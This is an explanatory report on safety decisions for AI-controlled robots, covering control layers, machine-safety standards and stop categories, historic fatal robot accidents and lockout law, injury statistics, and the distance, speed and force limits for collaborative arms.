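# Safety-critical decisions by AI-controlled robots at customer sites: motion control, physical contact with people, and human review

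## How a robot's movements are decided, and who is responsible for them

An AI-controlled robot uses a trained neural network to generate at least some of its movements. Older industrial robots repeat a path that an engineer programmed, while an AI-controlled robot computes a new path from what its cameras and other sensors record at that moment. Companies run AI-controlled robots in factories, warehouses, homes and public places. These are all customer environments, which the robot's user controls and its maker does not.

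Some of these movements can injure people, so someone has to decide which movements the robot may make, what limits apply near a person, and which decisions need approval first. Human review means that an authorised person examines a decision and approves it before it takes effect. Human intervention means that a person stops the robot or takes over its controls while it is running. Offices rely on review for software that drafts invoices and emails, because a draft can wait until someone has read it. Much of robot safety follows from the fact that a robot arm in mid-swing cannot wait for approval.

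### From an instruction to the motors

When a warehouse worker tells a robot, "bring that bin", three layers of software decide how it moves. The top layer, a planner, matches the words to an object in the camera image and splits the job into steps (drive to the shelf, grasp, lift, carry, put down). Planning takes from a fraction of a second to several seconds. The middle layer, a motion policy, turns each step into target positions for the joints many times a second. In many recent robots, this policy is part of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The bottom layer, a joint controller, compares each target with the joint's measured position and corrects the motor roughly every millisecond. For all three layers, "decide" means only that the software computes one movement out of many possible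 ones.

Figure, a US company that builds humanoid robots, has published rates for its own version of this stack. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a slow network called System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, System 1 issues joint targets for the whole body 200 times a second, and System 0 handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* puts the slow layer of the first Helix, from February 2025, at about 7 to 9 cycles a second. A hand moving at one metre per second travels one millimetre in a cycle of System 0, five millimetres between two joint targets from System 1, and 11 to 14 centimetres between two outputs of the first Helix's slow layer.

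System 0 is a neural network with 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Engineers can't review its weights line by line before release, as they could with code, so approval has to rest on tests. Figure has published little test evidence. Its main demonstration is a four-minute run in which the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company didn't give error rates or the number of attempts.

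An error in one layer of control carries into the layers below it, and even a good joint controller will move the arm precisely to a wrong target. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe robot control as a closed loop, in which every movement changes the scene and the next decision starts from new sensor readings. The scene also changes while the software computes, so a target that was correct when the cameras recorded it can be out of date before the arm reaches it. In their example, a gripper closes and misses a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late, and the miss alone does not show which of these caused it.

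For that reason industrial machines have a further system to limit or stop the movement, whatever the other layers have computed. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's accident insurers, divides a machine's control system into safety-related parts and the rest, and notes that the rest is usually much larger. The safety-related parts form a short chain of a sensor, some logic, and a switch that acts on the motors. On the bin robot, the sensor might be a laser scanner near the floor that triggers a stop when anything comes within a set distance. The scanner works without data about bins or instructions. It runs all the time beside the other layers and has to react in a fraction of a second, because the arm then needs time to come to rest. ISO 13849-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), allows the safety-related parts to be built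 into the main control system.

Figure describes no such separate system in its announcement. It credits System 0 with making every motion smooth, safe and stable, which is a claim about how well a learned controller performs. A safety engineer would instead ask how often the protection fails when somebody needs it.

### Hazard, risk and the reliability of protection

The terms harm, hazard, and risk come from ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The moving arm of the bin robot is a hazard even at night in an empty building. The risk depends on who comes near the arm, how often, and how it would injure them.

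A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes too close. Engineers set the reliability it needs by asking whether the injury would be slight (normally reversible) or serious (irreversible or fatal), whether people are exposed often (more than once every 15 minutes) or for long, and whether a person could realistically get out of the way. IFA lays out these three questions as a branching diagram. Three favourable answers lead to the lowest of five performance levels, PL a, and three unfavourable ones to the highest, PL e. If the bin robot could crush someone against a shelf in an aisle that people use all day, the safety function that prevents this needs PL e when the arm is too fast to dodge and PL d when it is slow enough.

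Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The first two columns below come from IFA, and the third converts the range into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 to 114 years |
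| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These times are much shorter across a large fleet. A thousand robots running around the clock accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so a safety function at PL d would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet roughly one to nine times a year. Such a failure injures someone only if a person needs the function before anyone notices and repairs the fault.

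These failure rates describe only how often components break at random. IFA treats errors in specification, design or software separately, as systematic failures, and warns that even excellent failure rates are of no use if the designers overlooked something fundamental. The choice of performance level is also partly a matter of judgement, since ISO acknowledges in ISO 13849-1 that any method of estimating risk gives varying results because its criteria are subjective. The scheme is a poor fit for a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which can output a dangerous movement without any component having failed. Researchers have to measure the model's behaviour in tests instead, and engineers usually place the safety function outside it.

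### Safe states and stops

When something fails, a machine should go to a safe state, a condition in which it cannot hurt anyone. For an arm bolted to the floor, this normally means standing still, often with the motors unpowered. But IFA notes that gravity can pull a vertical axis down once the power is off, so the designer may have to add a mechanical brake. A walking robot that loses power falls over. On the road, the usual safe manoeuvre can also cause harm. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* how a self-driving taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the situation and pulled the car over when it should have stayed where it was.

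A robot's safety system triggers a protective stop automatically, for instance when a scanner detects a person, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. The robot maker ABB specifies in *What is an emergency stop?*, the manual for one of its industrial arms, that an emergency stop takes precedence over every other control and lasts until someone resets it by hand.

In machine safety, the red emergency stop button is a backup to the main protection. IFA classes it as a complementary measure for cases where guards and protective devices have failed or someone has defeated them. Designers may not weaken those devices because a button exists. How quickly a supervisor can press the button is a separate question, which becomes urgent when the robot is operated remotely.

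An international electrical standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm can then leave its programmed path, since each joint brakes as fast as it can.
- Category 1 uses the motors to brake the arm along its path and cuts the power when the arm stands still.
- Category 2 also brakes under control but leaves the power on, so that the motors hold the arm in position.

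The Danish maker Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or a fault appears, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 2 when a protective device trips. ABB's emergency stop, by contrast, defaults to category 0, and *Safety manual for robot*, which covers ABB's controllers, gives category 0 or 1 for protective stops. So a customer who knows only that a robot has a protective stop can't tell whether the arm will hold its load or lose drive power.

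### Which decisions people make

The robot determines on its own the path of its arm, its grip, its speed within its limits and when to make a protective stop. People make the decisions that set the conditions for those choices, and four parties share them: the maker, the integrator (the company that builds the robot into a working installation at the customer's site), the customer and the worker.

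The maker sets the design limits, such as how fast the arm can move, how soon it can stop and which safety functions it has, but this does not make the maker responsible for a finished workplace. In part 1 of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, ISO (2025) treats a robot on its own as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the completed application, which includes the workpiece, the task program and the equipment around the robot (ISO, 2025). The distinction matters because the same arm moving at the same speed is a different hazard with a knife than with a gripper. ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be verified as collaborative.

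The integrator decides the site layout and safety settings, with the customer's approval. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, advises in its Technical Manual that the integrator assess the risks of each application, ideally with the employer and the workers, and that the employer review and approve the safeguards. Before the first start-up, the integrator tests the installation on site and the customer verifies the result. The customer must then keep the installation in that condition. A quick way to check that the safety settings haven't changed is to compare checksums, short numbers computed from the settings that change if anyone alters one. Some employers integrate robots themselves and so take on the integrator's duties too.

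Software release fits less neatly into this order. Gao and colleagues separate releasing new network weights, which requires validation first, from activating them on a robot. The maker would naturally decide on release, but either the maker or the customer could decide on activation, depending on who controls updates. Activation matters because an update can arrive long after the site tests. If only the weights had changed, a checksum over the safety settings would not reveal the update. The speed limit and the scanner would still work, but the robot might now carry the bin over a colleague's head where it used to go around. The standards are only starting to cover this. In a draft revision of ISO 12100, ISO (2025) added a reference to the evolving behaviour of AI to the part on identifying hazards. The revision was still unfinished in 2026, when DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), a draft dated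 July, was open for comment until September 14.

There is a similar gap in task authorisation. In OSHA's worked example, a risk assessment begins with the intended use and a list of every task that people will do around the robot, including foreseeable misuse. That works for a robot that loads one press, but a robot that accepts spoken instructions has no fixed list of tasks unless the customer writes one and somebody enforces it. The list may include "bring that bin" but not "bring that bin up the ladder", and the worker giving the instruction may not know which requests are allowed.

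After a fault, a person on the spot should restart the robot, because someone has to see that the danger zone is empty. IFA describes the manual reset as the acknowledgement that it is. OSHA gives an example of what can happen without this check. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker. OSHA also names time pressure as a source of accidents, since people in a hurry to resume production skip steps and overlook colleagues. A restart button therefore counts as human review only if the person pressing it can see the zone and has time to look.

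This division of labour depends on the robot being in a workplace. ISO wrote the 10218 series for places that are closed to the public and admit only working adults, and the scope of part 1 (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. A home usually has no integrator, no site acceptance test and no employer to approve the safeguards, so most of the decisions fall to the maker.

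### Robots and business software

There are four arguments, some stronger than others, that a company should treat a robot's decisions more strictly than those of software that pays invoices or answers customers.

One argument is that nobody can undo an injury. Yang and colleagues call the consequences of physical action "physically irreversible". By contrast, a company that has paid the wrong invoice can usually ask for the money back. This argument is good for movements that could maim or kill, but weak for those that could at worst leave a bruise, because bruises heal.

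Time seems to me the most distinctive argument against having a person review each movement. An invoice can wait an hour for a reviewer with little harm, because it doesn't change. But a joint target is out of date within a fraction of a second, and holding the robot while someone reads it may leave a load in the air or a walking machine off balance. Reviewing each movement would make the robot useless, or dangerous in a new way, rather than safer.

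A worker trained on the robot has at least learned about the risk, though it is debatable how freely anyone accepts a risk that comes with the job. Bystanders, such as a cleaner crossing the aisle, a visitor or a child at home, have not agreed to anything. OSHA says assessors should count nearby workers and passers-by, and that cleaning staff who may pass the guards should get training, but no employer can train the general public. Business software also affects outsiders, so consent separates trained workers from everyone else more clearly than it separates robots from software.

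The fourth argument is that one software error can reach a whole fleet. This is true, and duplicate hardware does not help, because every copy contains the same error. A faulty credit model running in every branch of a bank poses the same problem. Robots differ in that some of the harm they cause may be impossible to correct by the time the company recalls the update.

One objection to this is that many decisions involving no robot also do grave harm. A family can lose its home because a loan was wrongly refused, and a patient can die because a triage system ranked them too low. Most of what a warehouse robot does, such as moving an empty bin inside a locked enclosure, endangers nobody. Machine-safety standards do not settle how these harms compare, because ISO 12100 counts only harm to people's bodies and health, which excludes property damage and the loss of a home.

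I think the objection is right that severity and reversibility should determine how much scrutiny a decision gets. Machine safety already works this way. IFA's three questions are about the injury, the exposure and the chance of escape, not whether the machine contains AI. Yang and colleagues take a compatible view of governance in general. They keep some rules from digital AI unchanged, such as collecting no more data than necessary. They rework others, such as accountability, and add a few that office software never needed, such as functional safety certification.

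The objection does not address when a person can review a decision. A nurse can often check a triage recommendation before anyone acts on it, and a loan officer can reopen a file. With the bin robot, a person has to check the speed limit, aisle layout, software version and list of permitted tasks before the robot moves, or review the situation while it is stopped, before pressing restart.

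## Deaths in fenced robot cells, from 1979 to the recent record

Factories have traditionally separated industrial robots from people by putting the robots in cells, which are areas behind a fence or a light curtain. Anyone entering a cell should stop the robots first. In two fatal accidents 39 years apart, a worker dealing with a fault came within reach of a machine that was still running. Nothing suggests that AI controlled either machine. Both deaths depended on decisions people made about when a machine could run and who could be near it.

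### Robert Williams, 1979

Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford plant in Michigan. An automated system from a division of Litton Industries stored parts there on several levels and fetched them with one-ton transfer vehicles. On January 25, 1979, Williams climbed to the third level while the vehicles were still active, and one struck him from behind and crushed him. This account comes from Posch's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026). The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) agrees on the main points but dates the death to January 26. The robot kept working, as Layne (2023) notes in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, and half an hour passed before anyone found him.

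Accounts differ on why he went up. According to the Court of Appeals, he was investigating a malfunction. In Posch's version, the inventory system had a fault and someone asked him to fetch parts by hand. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he went up because the robot was too slow. In every version, the dangerous decision was to let a person into the racks while the vehicles could move. If someone asked him to go, that person shared in the decision, but none of these accounts gives a name.

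Switching the system off first would have prevented the death. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Litton argued that Ford had agreed to train its staff and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. Williams's family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Both complaints may have been justified. People can forget to switch on a lock-out, or skip it when they are in a hurry, but a gate that stopped the vehicles whenever it opened would have worked anyway.

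A jury found against Litton and awarded the family $10 million. Litton settled for less, without admitting negligence, and tried to recover the money from Ford. The Michigan Supreme Court refused, because workers' compensation law shields an employer from such a claim unless the employer has expressly agreed to pay, so it did not have to decide whether Ford had broken its promise. Litton bore the cost of the settlement even though Ford controlled who went into the racks. Under that ruling, a robot maker that wants the customer to cover such a loss has to include an express agreement in the contract.

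### A restart to check a repair, 2018

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's short summary of a death on March 29, 2018, at an unnamed employer. A 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to troubleshoot and adjust a sensor, then told the robot operator to restart the equipment so that the worker could watch it run and confirm that the problem was gone. Three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's pod, or work area. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig (a fixture for holding or guiding parts), where a probe pierced the skull.

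Two decisions led to this. The worker asked for the restart, which the operator carried out, and the worker alone then decided to step into the pod. The second decision was the more immediate cause, since the robots had already run twice without hurting anyone. OSHA's summary gives no reason why the worker stepped in. OSHA's Technical Manual names over-familiarity as the most common problem, in which people who know an installation well put themselves in dangerous positions, but nobody can tell whether that happened here.

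The summary also does not show where the worker stood during the first two cycles. If the worker was inside the fence, the restart was a mistake, because the operator started three robots with a person in the cell. If the worker was outside, a gate switch or light curtain should have stopped the robots as soon as the worker went in. Either there was no such device where the worker entered, it failed, or someone had bypassed it.

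So two people had authorized the restart, including the worker it killed. Their approval gave little protection unless somebody also made sure that the danger zone was empty, as a manual reset requires. Even that check would not have been enough if the worker walked in two cycles later, so something has to keep people out for as long as the robots run. According to the trade magazine Control Design, US rules likewise require the guard to be a device that does not rely on workers' skill or attentiveness.

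Some repairs require a person inside the fence with the power on. For these, OSHA advises putting the robot in manual mode, which limits its speed to 250 millimeters per second. The person inside holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while it is held in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot. This gives control to the person in danger instead of an operator at a panel. However, some faults appear only at full speed, and a worker has to watch for those from outside the fence.

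### What US law required

Lockout means switching off a machine's power and putting a physical lock on the switch so that nobody can restart the machine while someone is working on it. OSHA had no general lockout standard when Williams died, but the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, already required employers to keep the workplace free from recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA issued its lockout standard on September 1, 1989, requiring employers to write shutdown procedures, train staff in them and inspect their use.

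The standard was therefore in force in 2018. It covers servicing and maintenance, including adjusting and unjamming machines, where an unexpected start could injure someone. According to OSHA's *Lockout-Tagout Interactive Training Program*, it also applies to servicing during normal production if a worker has to bypass a guard or put any part of the body into a danger zone. It would normally cover adjusting a sensor inside a robot cell.

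The standard even provides for what the worker wanted to do, which was to run the machine and see whether the repair had succeeded. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout* sets out the order of steps:

1. Clear tools and materials from the machine.
2. Get everyone out of the area.
3. Remove the locks.
4. Switch on the power and run the test.
5. Switch the power off and put the locks back before doing any more work.

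The check on where people are therefore comes before the power goes on. In the 2018 accident, the fifth step would have been decisive wherever the worker had been standing, because anyone who wanted to check the sensor again after two good cycles would have had to cut the power first.

People in the robot industry disagree about what counts as lockout and when the law requires it, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*. They often argue about the exception that lets employers use other effective protection instead of lockout for minor servicing during production, such as clearing a small jam.

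OSHA enforces its rules against employers, mainly through inspections and citations, and does not approve robot installations before they start up. According to Control Design, OSHA can issue a citation only if an employer violated an applicable standard or the general duty clause and an employee was exposed to a hazard as a result. As of August 2026, OSHA had no standard specifically for robots, according to its *Robotics*, and relied on its general rules for lockout, machine guarding and electrical safety. The 2025 industrial robot standard is voluntary in the United States, though OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard. The European Union, by contrast, has binding requirements for machinery.

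The word "recognized" could be hard to apply to AI-controlled robots. Employers know that a moving arm can crush someone, but if a neural network produced a movement that nobody had seen before, the employer could argue that this particular hazard was not recognized.

### How typical these deaths are

Layne's study is the main count of US robot deaths, although the years it covers don't include the deaths of Williams or the worker killed in 2018. Layne works at NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research. He searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. The census draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files.

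Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Of these, 34 involved robots that were fixed in place, and in 32 a robot moving under its own power struck the person. The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 cases (59%), though the true share may be higher because many early descriptions were brief. Seventeen of the 24 specify the work, and in 12 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but Layne warns that fuller descriptions may explain the rise.

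Maintenance is probably more dangerous than production, hour for hour, since most cells spend far more time in production than under repair. But nobody has counted the hours that people spend near robots in either situation, so the study cannot give a rate. The high share of deaths during maintenance may also reflect how well fences work during production. If a fence keeps everyone out while the robot is in production, the remaining deaths will mostly be among people who had a reason to go in. An installation without a fence may have a very different pattern of accidents.

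Some people enter a robot's cell without stopping the robot, even though the fence gives them a safe way to do so. In Japan in 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over a fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. He accidentally started the robot, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. Posch recounts that in Michigan in 1984, a die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal, three weeks after a one-week robotics course. His death shows that a robot can still be dangerous to someone it has trapped after it stops moving. According to the CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole and stalled, but kept pressing against his chest.

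The total of 41 is uncertain. *Robot safety works both ways*, published in Business Insurance, reported an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. The difference probably comes from how each count defined a robot and confirmed its involvement. Layne believes his own figure is too low, partly because he did not search for terms such as "manipulator". Deaths stayed roughly level while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests the risk per robot fell, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of hours of exposure in US workplaces.

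Injury counts depend even more on the reporting rules. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe-injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots were involved in 54, and the main injuries were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which mostly caused broken legs and feet. The study's summary does not say what share of the accidents happened during maintenance.

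Those reports include an injury only if it leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye, and OSHA records deaths separately. The reports also leave out private employers in states that run their own safety programs, so they cover only about half of the US workforce, by OSHA's estimate. Michigan, one of those states, tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's study.

Workers' compensation claims include many more minor injuries than the severe-injury reports do. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and confirmed 1,076. That is about 54 a year in one state, compared with fewer than 10 a year in the severe-injury reports. About 85% of the claims involved only medical care or at most seven days off work, and many came from strains and falls rather than from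 a moving robot. The researchers classed 76% of the claims as collaborative, but that category included tasks such as welding and material handling, so the figure does not measure accidents with modern collaborative arms.

Annual claims in Ohio fell by about half over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they had no reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate rates. Claims would also have fallen if fewer people worked near robots.

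These low numbers are not evidence that AI-controlled robots are either safe or dangerous. Layne judged that most of the deaths he found involved traditional industrial machines, and the Ohio claims end before the first vision-language-action models appeared. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024) gave no newer count of deaths and still cited Layne after an update on October 28, 2026.

AI control changes what a test run can show someone checking a repair. If a robot repeats a programmed path, two good cycles are strong evidence of where its arm will go in the third, though this did not save the worker in 2018. A robot that computes a new path each time may move somewhere else in the third cycle, so watching the first two tells a person less about where it is safe to stand.

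## A robot arm beside a worker: distance, speed and force limits

Suppose an arm picks metal brackets out of a tray and hands them to a worker at a bench, with no fence between them. This is a collaborative application, an installation designed for a person and a moving robot to share the same space. Without a fence, the integrator has to limit how close the arm may come to the worker while moving, how fast it moves, and how hard it can hit. The extra work can be worthwhile. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, cite research in which people and robots working together cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with people working alone.

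### Risk assessment and safety functions

The integrator works mainly from part 2 of ISO 10218, which begins with a risk assessment. For collaborative applications, ISO adds a separate assessment of contacts between the moving parts and the worker. Here the integrator would list every place where the arm, the gripper or the bracket could touch the worker, and the part of the body each would hit. The results depend heavily on the object the robot carries. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

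The integrator also has to work out whether the worker could move away. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by ISO committee member Matthias Umbreit, distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move away. In quasi-static contact, it traps the body part, such as a hand between the gripper and the bench.

The assessment leads to a set of safety functions. The 2011 edition required performance level d (PL d) for practically all of them. The 2025 edition gives each function its own default level, and Umbreit lists four examples:

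| Safety function | When required | Effect | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | Stops all hazardous functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Always | Stops the hazardous functions that the protective device controls | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Always | Keeps the speed at or below 250 millimeters per second | PL d |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | Triggers a protective stop | PL d |

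The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four, which fits its role as a backup. An integrator may depart from a default only after a more thorough risk assessment and with more paperwork. ISO's table of contents lists the annex on safety function performance as normative, meaning that it contains requirements. Umbreit calls the annex with these levels informative, meaning that it offers guidance, but given ISO's listing, an integrator would be unwise to treat the levels as optional.

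Part 1 has changed in a similar way. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who works for Universal Robots and led the ISO working group, counts more than 20 required safety functions for the robot itself, up from just a few in 2011. Part 1 also introduces two classes of robot. Class I covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and PL b is usually enough for them. Umbreit expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into class II, and an arm that can lift metal brackets probably would too.

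Both parts now cover cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects safety. A speed limit is a stored setting, so an intruder who can change it over the network can remove the worker's protection. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 1 meter per second would roughly quadruple the force of a collision, according to the contact model below.

The United States and the European Union use the same ISO text. A3 (2025), the US robotics trade association, published both ISO parts as the American standard ANSI/A3 R15.06, replacing the 2012 edition. The United States then added its own part 3. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), it covers what users must do to keep a robot cell safe after installation, which the ISO parts did not cover. In the European Union, both ISO parts became harmonised standards on September 7, 2026, so a machine that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements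 they cover.

### Keeping the arm at a distance

One way to protect the worker is speed and separation monitoring, which keeps the robot far enough away to stop before contact. A scanner or camera locates the worker, and the safety system slows or stops the arm if the gap becomes too small. The smallest gap allowed is called the protective separation distance. ISO's 2016 specification, as reproduced by Certifico, defines it as running from "any moving hazardous part of the robot system" to any person in the shared workspace, and allows it to be fixed or variable.

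The distance is a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In the example, the worker walks toward the arm at 1.6 meters per second while the arm moves toward the worker at 1.0 meter per second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows at a constant rate to a stop over 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
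| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part, such as an outstretched arm, can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Part of the 0.30 m allowance |
| Z_d | Possible error in the measured position of the person | Part of the 0.30 m allowance |
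| Z_r | Possible error in the position of the robot | Part of the 0.30 m allowance |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

The worker's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.19 meters. Slowing the arm still shortens the distance considerably, because a slower arm stops sooner and the worker covers less ground before it does. At 0.25 meters per second, with equally hard braking, the arm stops in 0.075 seconds and the distance falls to 0.61 meters. About half of that is the allowance for reach and measurement errors, so a better sensor would reduce the distance more than slowing the arm further.

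The formula's result is only as accurate as the stopping time used in it. An arm that is stretched out or carrying a heavy load generally takes longer to stop, so the integrator needs the stopping time for the worst posture and the heaviest bracket. Part 1 of the ISO standard includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance. The formula also assumes that the robot is safe once it has stopped, which is not true of a walking robot that has to keep balancing.

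Distance can't protect the worker during the handover, because nobody can take a bracket from an arm that stays 1.19 meters away. The arm must either stay stopped until the worker has taken the bracket or move slowly and gently enough for a collision to be tolerable. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes research systems that switch between the two methods depending on how close the person is. An arm that relies on gentle contact alone has to move slowly even when the worker is across the room.

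### From a force limit to a speed limit

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force and pressure of contact below limits set for each part of the body. ISO published these limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. A force limit is hard to use directly because the force arises only once the arm has hit someone, so the integrator has to convert the limit into a maximum speed for the arm before contact.

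Zanella and colleagues derive this speed from a simple model of a collision. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k.

1. Before contact, the robot has a kinetic energy of ½ m_R v².
2. The tissue compresses until the robot and the body part move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
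3. At that moment, the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start. The difference is ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass.
4. The tissue has stored this energy. A spring under a force F stores F² / 2k.
5. Setting ½ μ v² equal to F² / 2k and solving for v gives the speed limit:

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces ISO's values for the chest: a maximum force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimeter and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The 140-newton limit applies to sustained contact. ISO allows 280 newtons for contact shorter than half a second.

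If the arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the reduced mass is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kilograms. The stiffness is 25,000 newtons per meter, so the square root of μk is about 447, and 280 / 447 gives a limit of about 0.63 meters per second. At that speed the arm has about 2 joules of kinetic energy. The chest absorbs 1.6 joules of it and compresses by 11 millimeters.

The speed in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person. If a worker walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 meters per second, the relative speed is already well over the limit, and no speed setting on the robot can prevent that.

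The effective mass of the arm is the least certain number in the calculation. ISO's rule is to add the load to half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load counts as 10 kilograms. But the mass a person would feel depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative", mostly because the rule overestimates this mass. Zanella and colleagues agree that it often does, but point out that in some postures the rule underestimates the mass, which makes the permitted speed too high. Underestimating the mass matters more for safety, even if it is rarer.

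The energy-tank paper also objects that the method treats every collision as fully inelastic, meaning the robot and the body don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues convincingly answer that the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any bounce, so a bounce can't change the peak.

### Where the force limits come from

According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the German accident insurers' institute derived the first limits, reference values for a simple model of the body, from literature and databases on injuries from mechanical loads. The University of Mainz then tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body, slowly pressing a small angular plunger against each point until the pressure began to hurt.

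The Mainz experiments covered only slow squeezing by a fairly narrow object. The limits for blunt contact and for impacts, including the 140 and 280 newtons for the chest, were still based on estimates from the literature. For this reason, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes most of ISO's limits as preliminary.

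Behrens and colleagues tried to replace them by testing 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body. To test slow squeezing, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer at one millimeter per second. The volunteer pressed a handheld switch as soon as the feeling changed from pressure to slight pain, which made the rod spring back.

To test impacts, the researchers struck volunteers with a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, roughly the range of a collaborative arm's effective mass. They raised its speed in steps of 0.05 meters per second, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could damage important nerves.

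The results for the chest were far below ISO's values. For a blunt impact, Behrens and colleagues propose 110 newtons instead of 280. In the worked example, this would cut the speed limit from 0.63 to about 0.25 meters per second. For slow squeezing with a blunt object, they propose 80 newtons at the breastbone and 60 at the chest muscle, instead of 140.

ISO doubles the force limit for brief contacts, which also looks too generous at the breastbone. The limits for blunt impacts averaged 1.8 times those for squeezing across the body, but only about 1.3 times there. The chest figures come from few people, though. Twenty volunteers took the blunt impacts at the breastbone, and the 95% confidence interval for that limit runs from 81 to 138 newtons.

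The researchers set each limit at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, as ISO does for squeezing by narrow objects, so a force at the limit would still hurt three quarters of people slightly. The limits also depend on the mix of men and women, and the researchers assumed that 70% of workers were men. Their fitted model gives a breastbone limit of about 77 newtons for a group of women and 133 for a group of men, so a limit for a mostly male workforce protects women less well.

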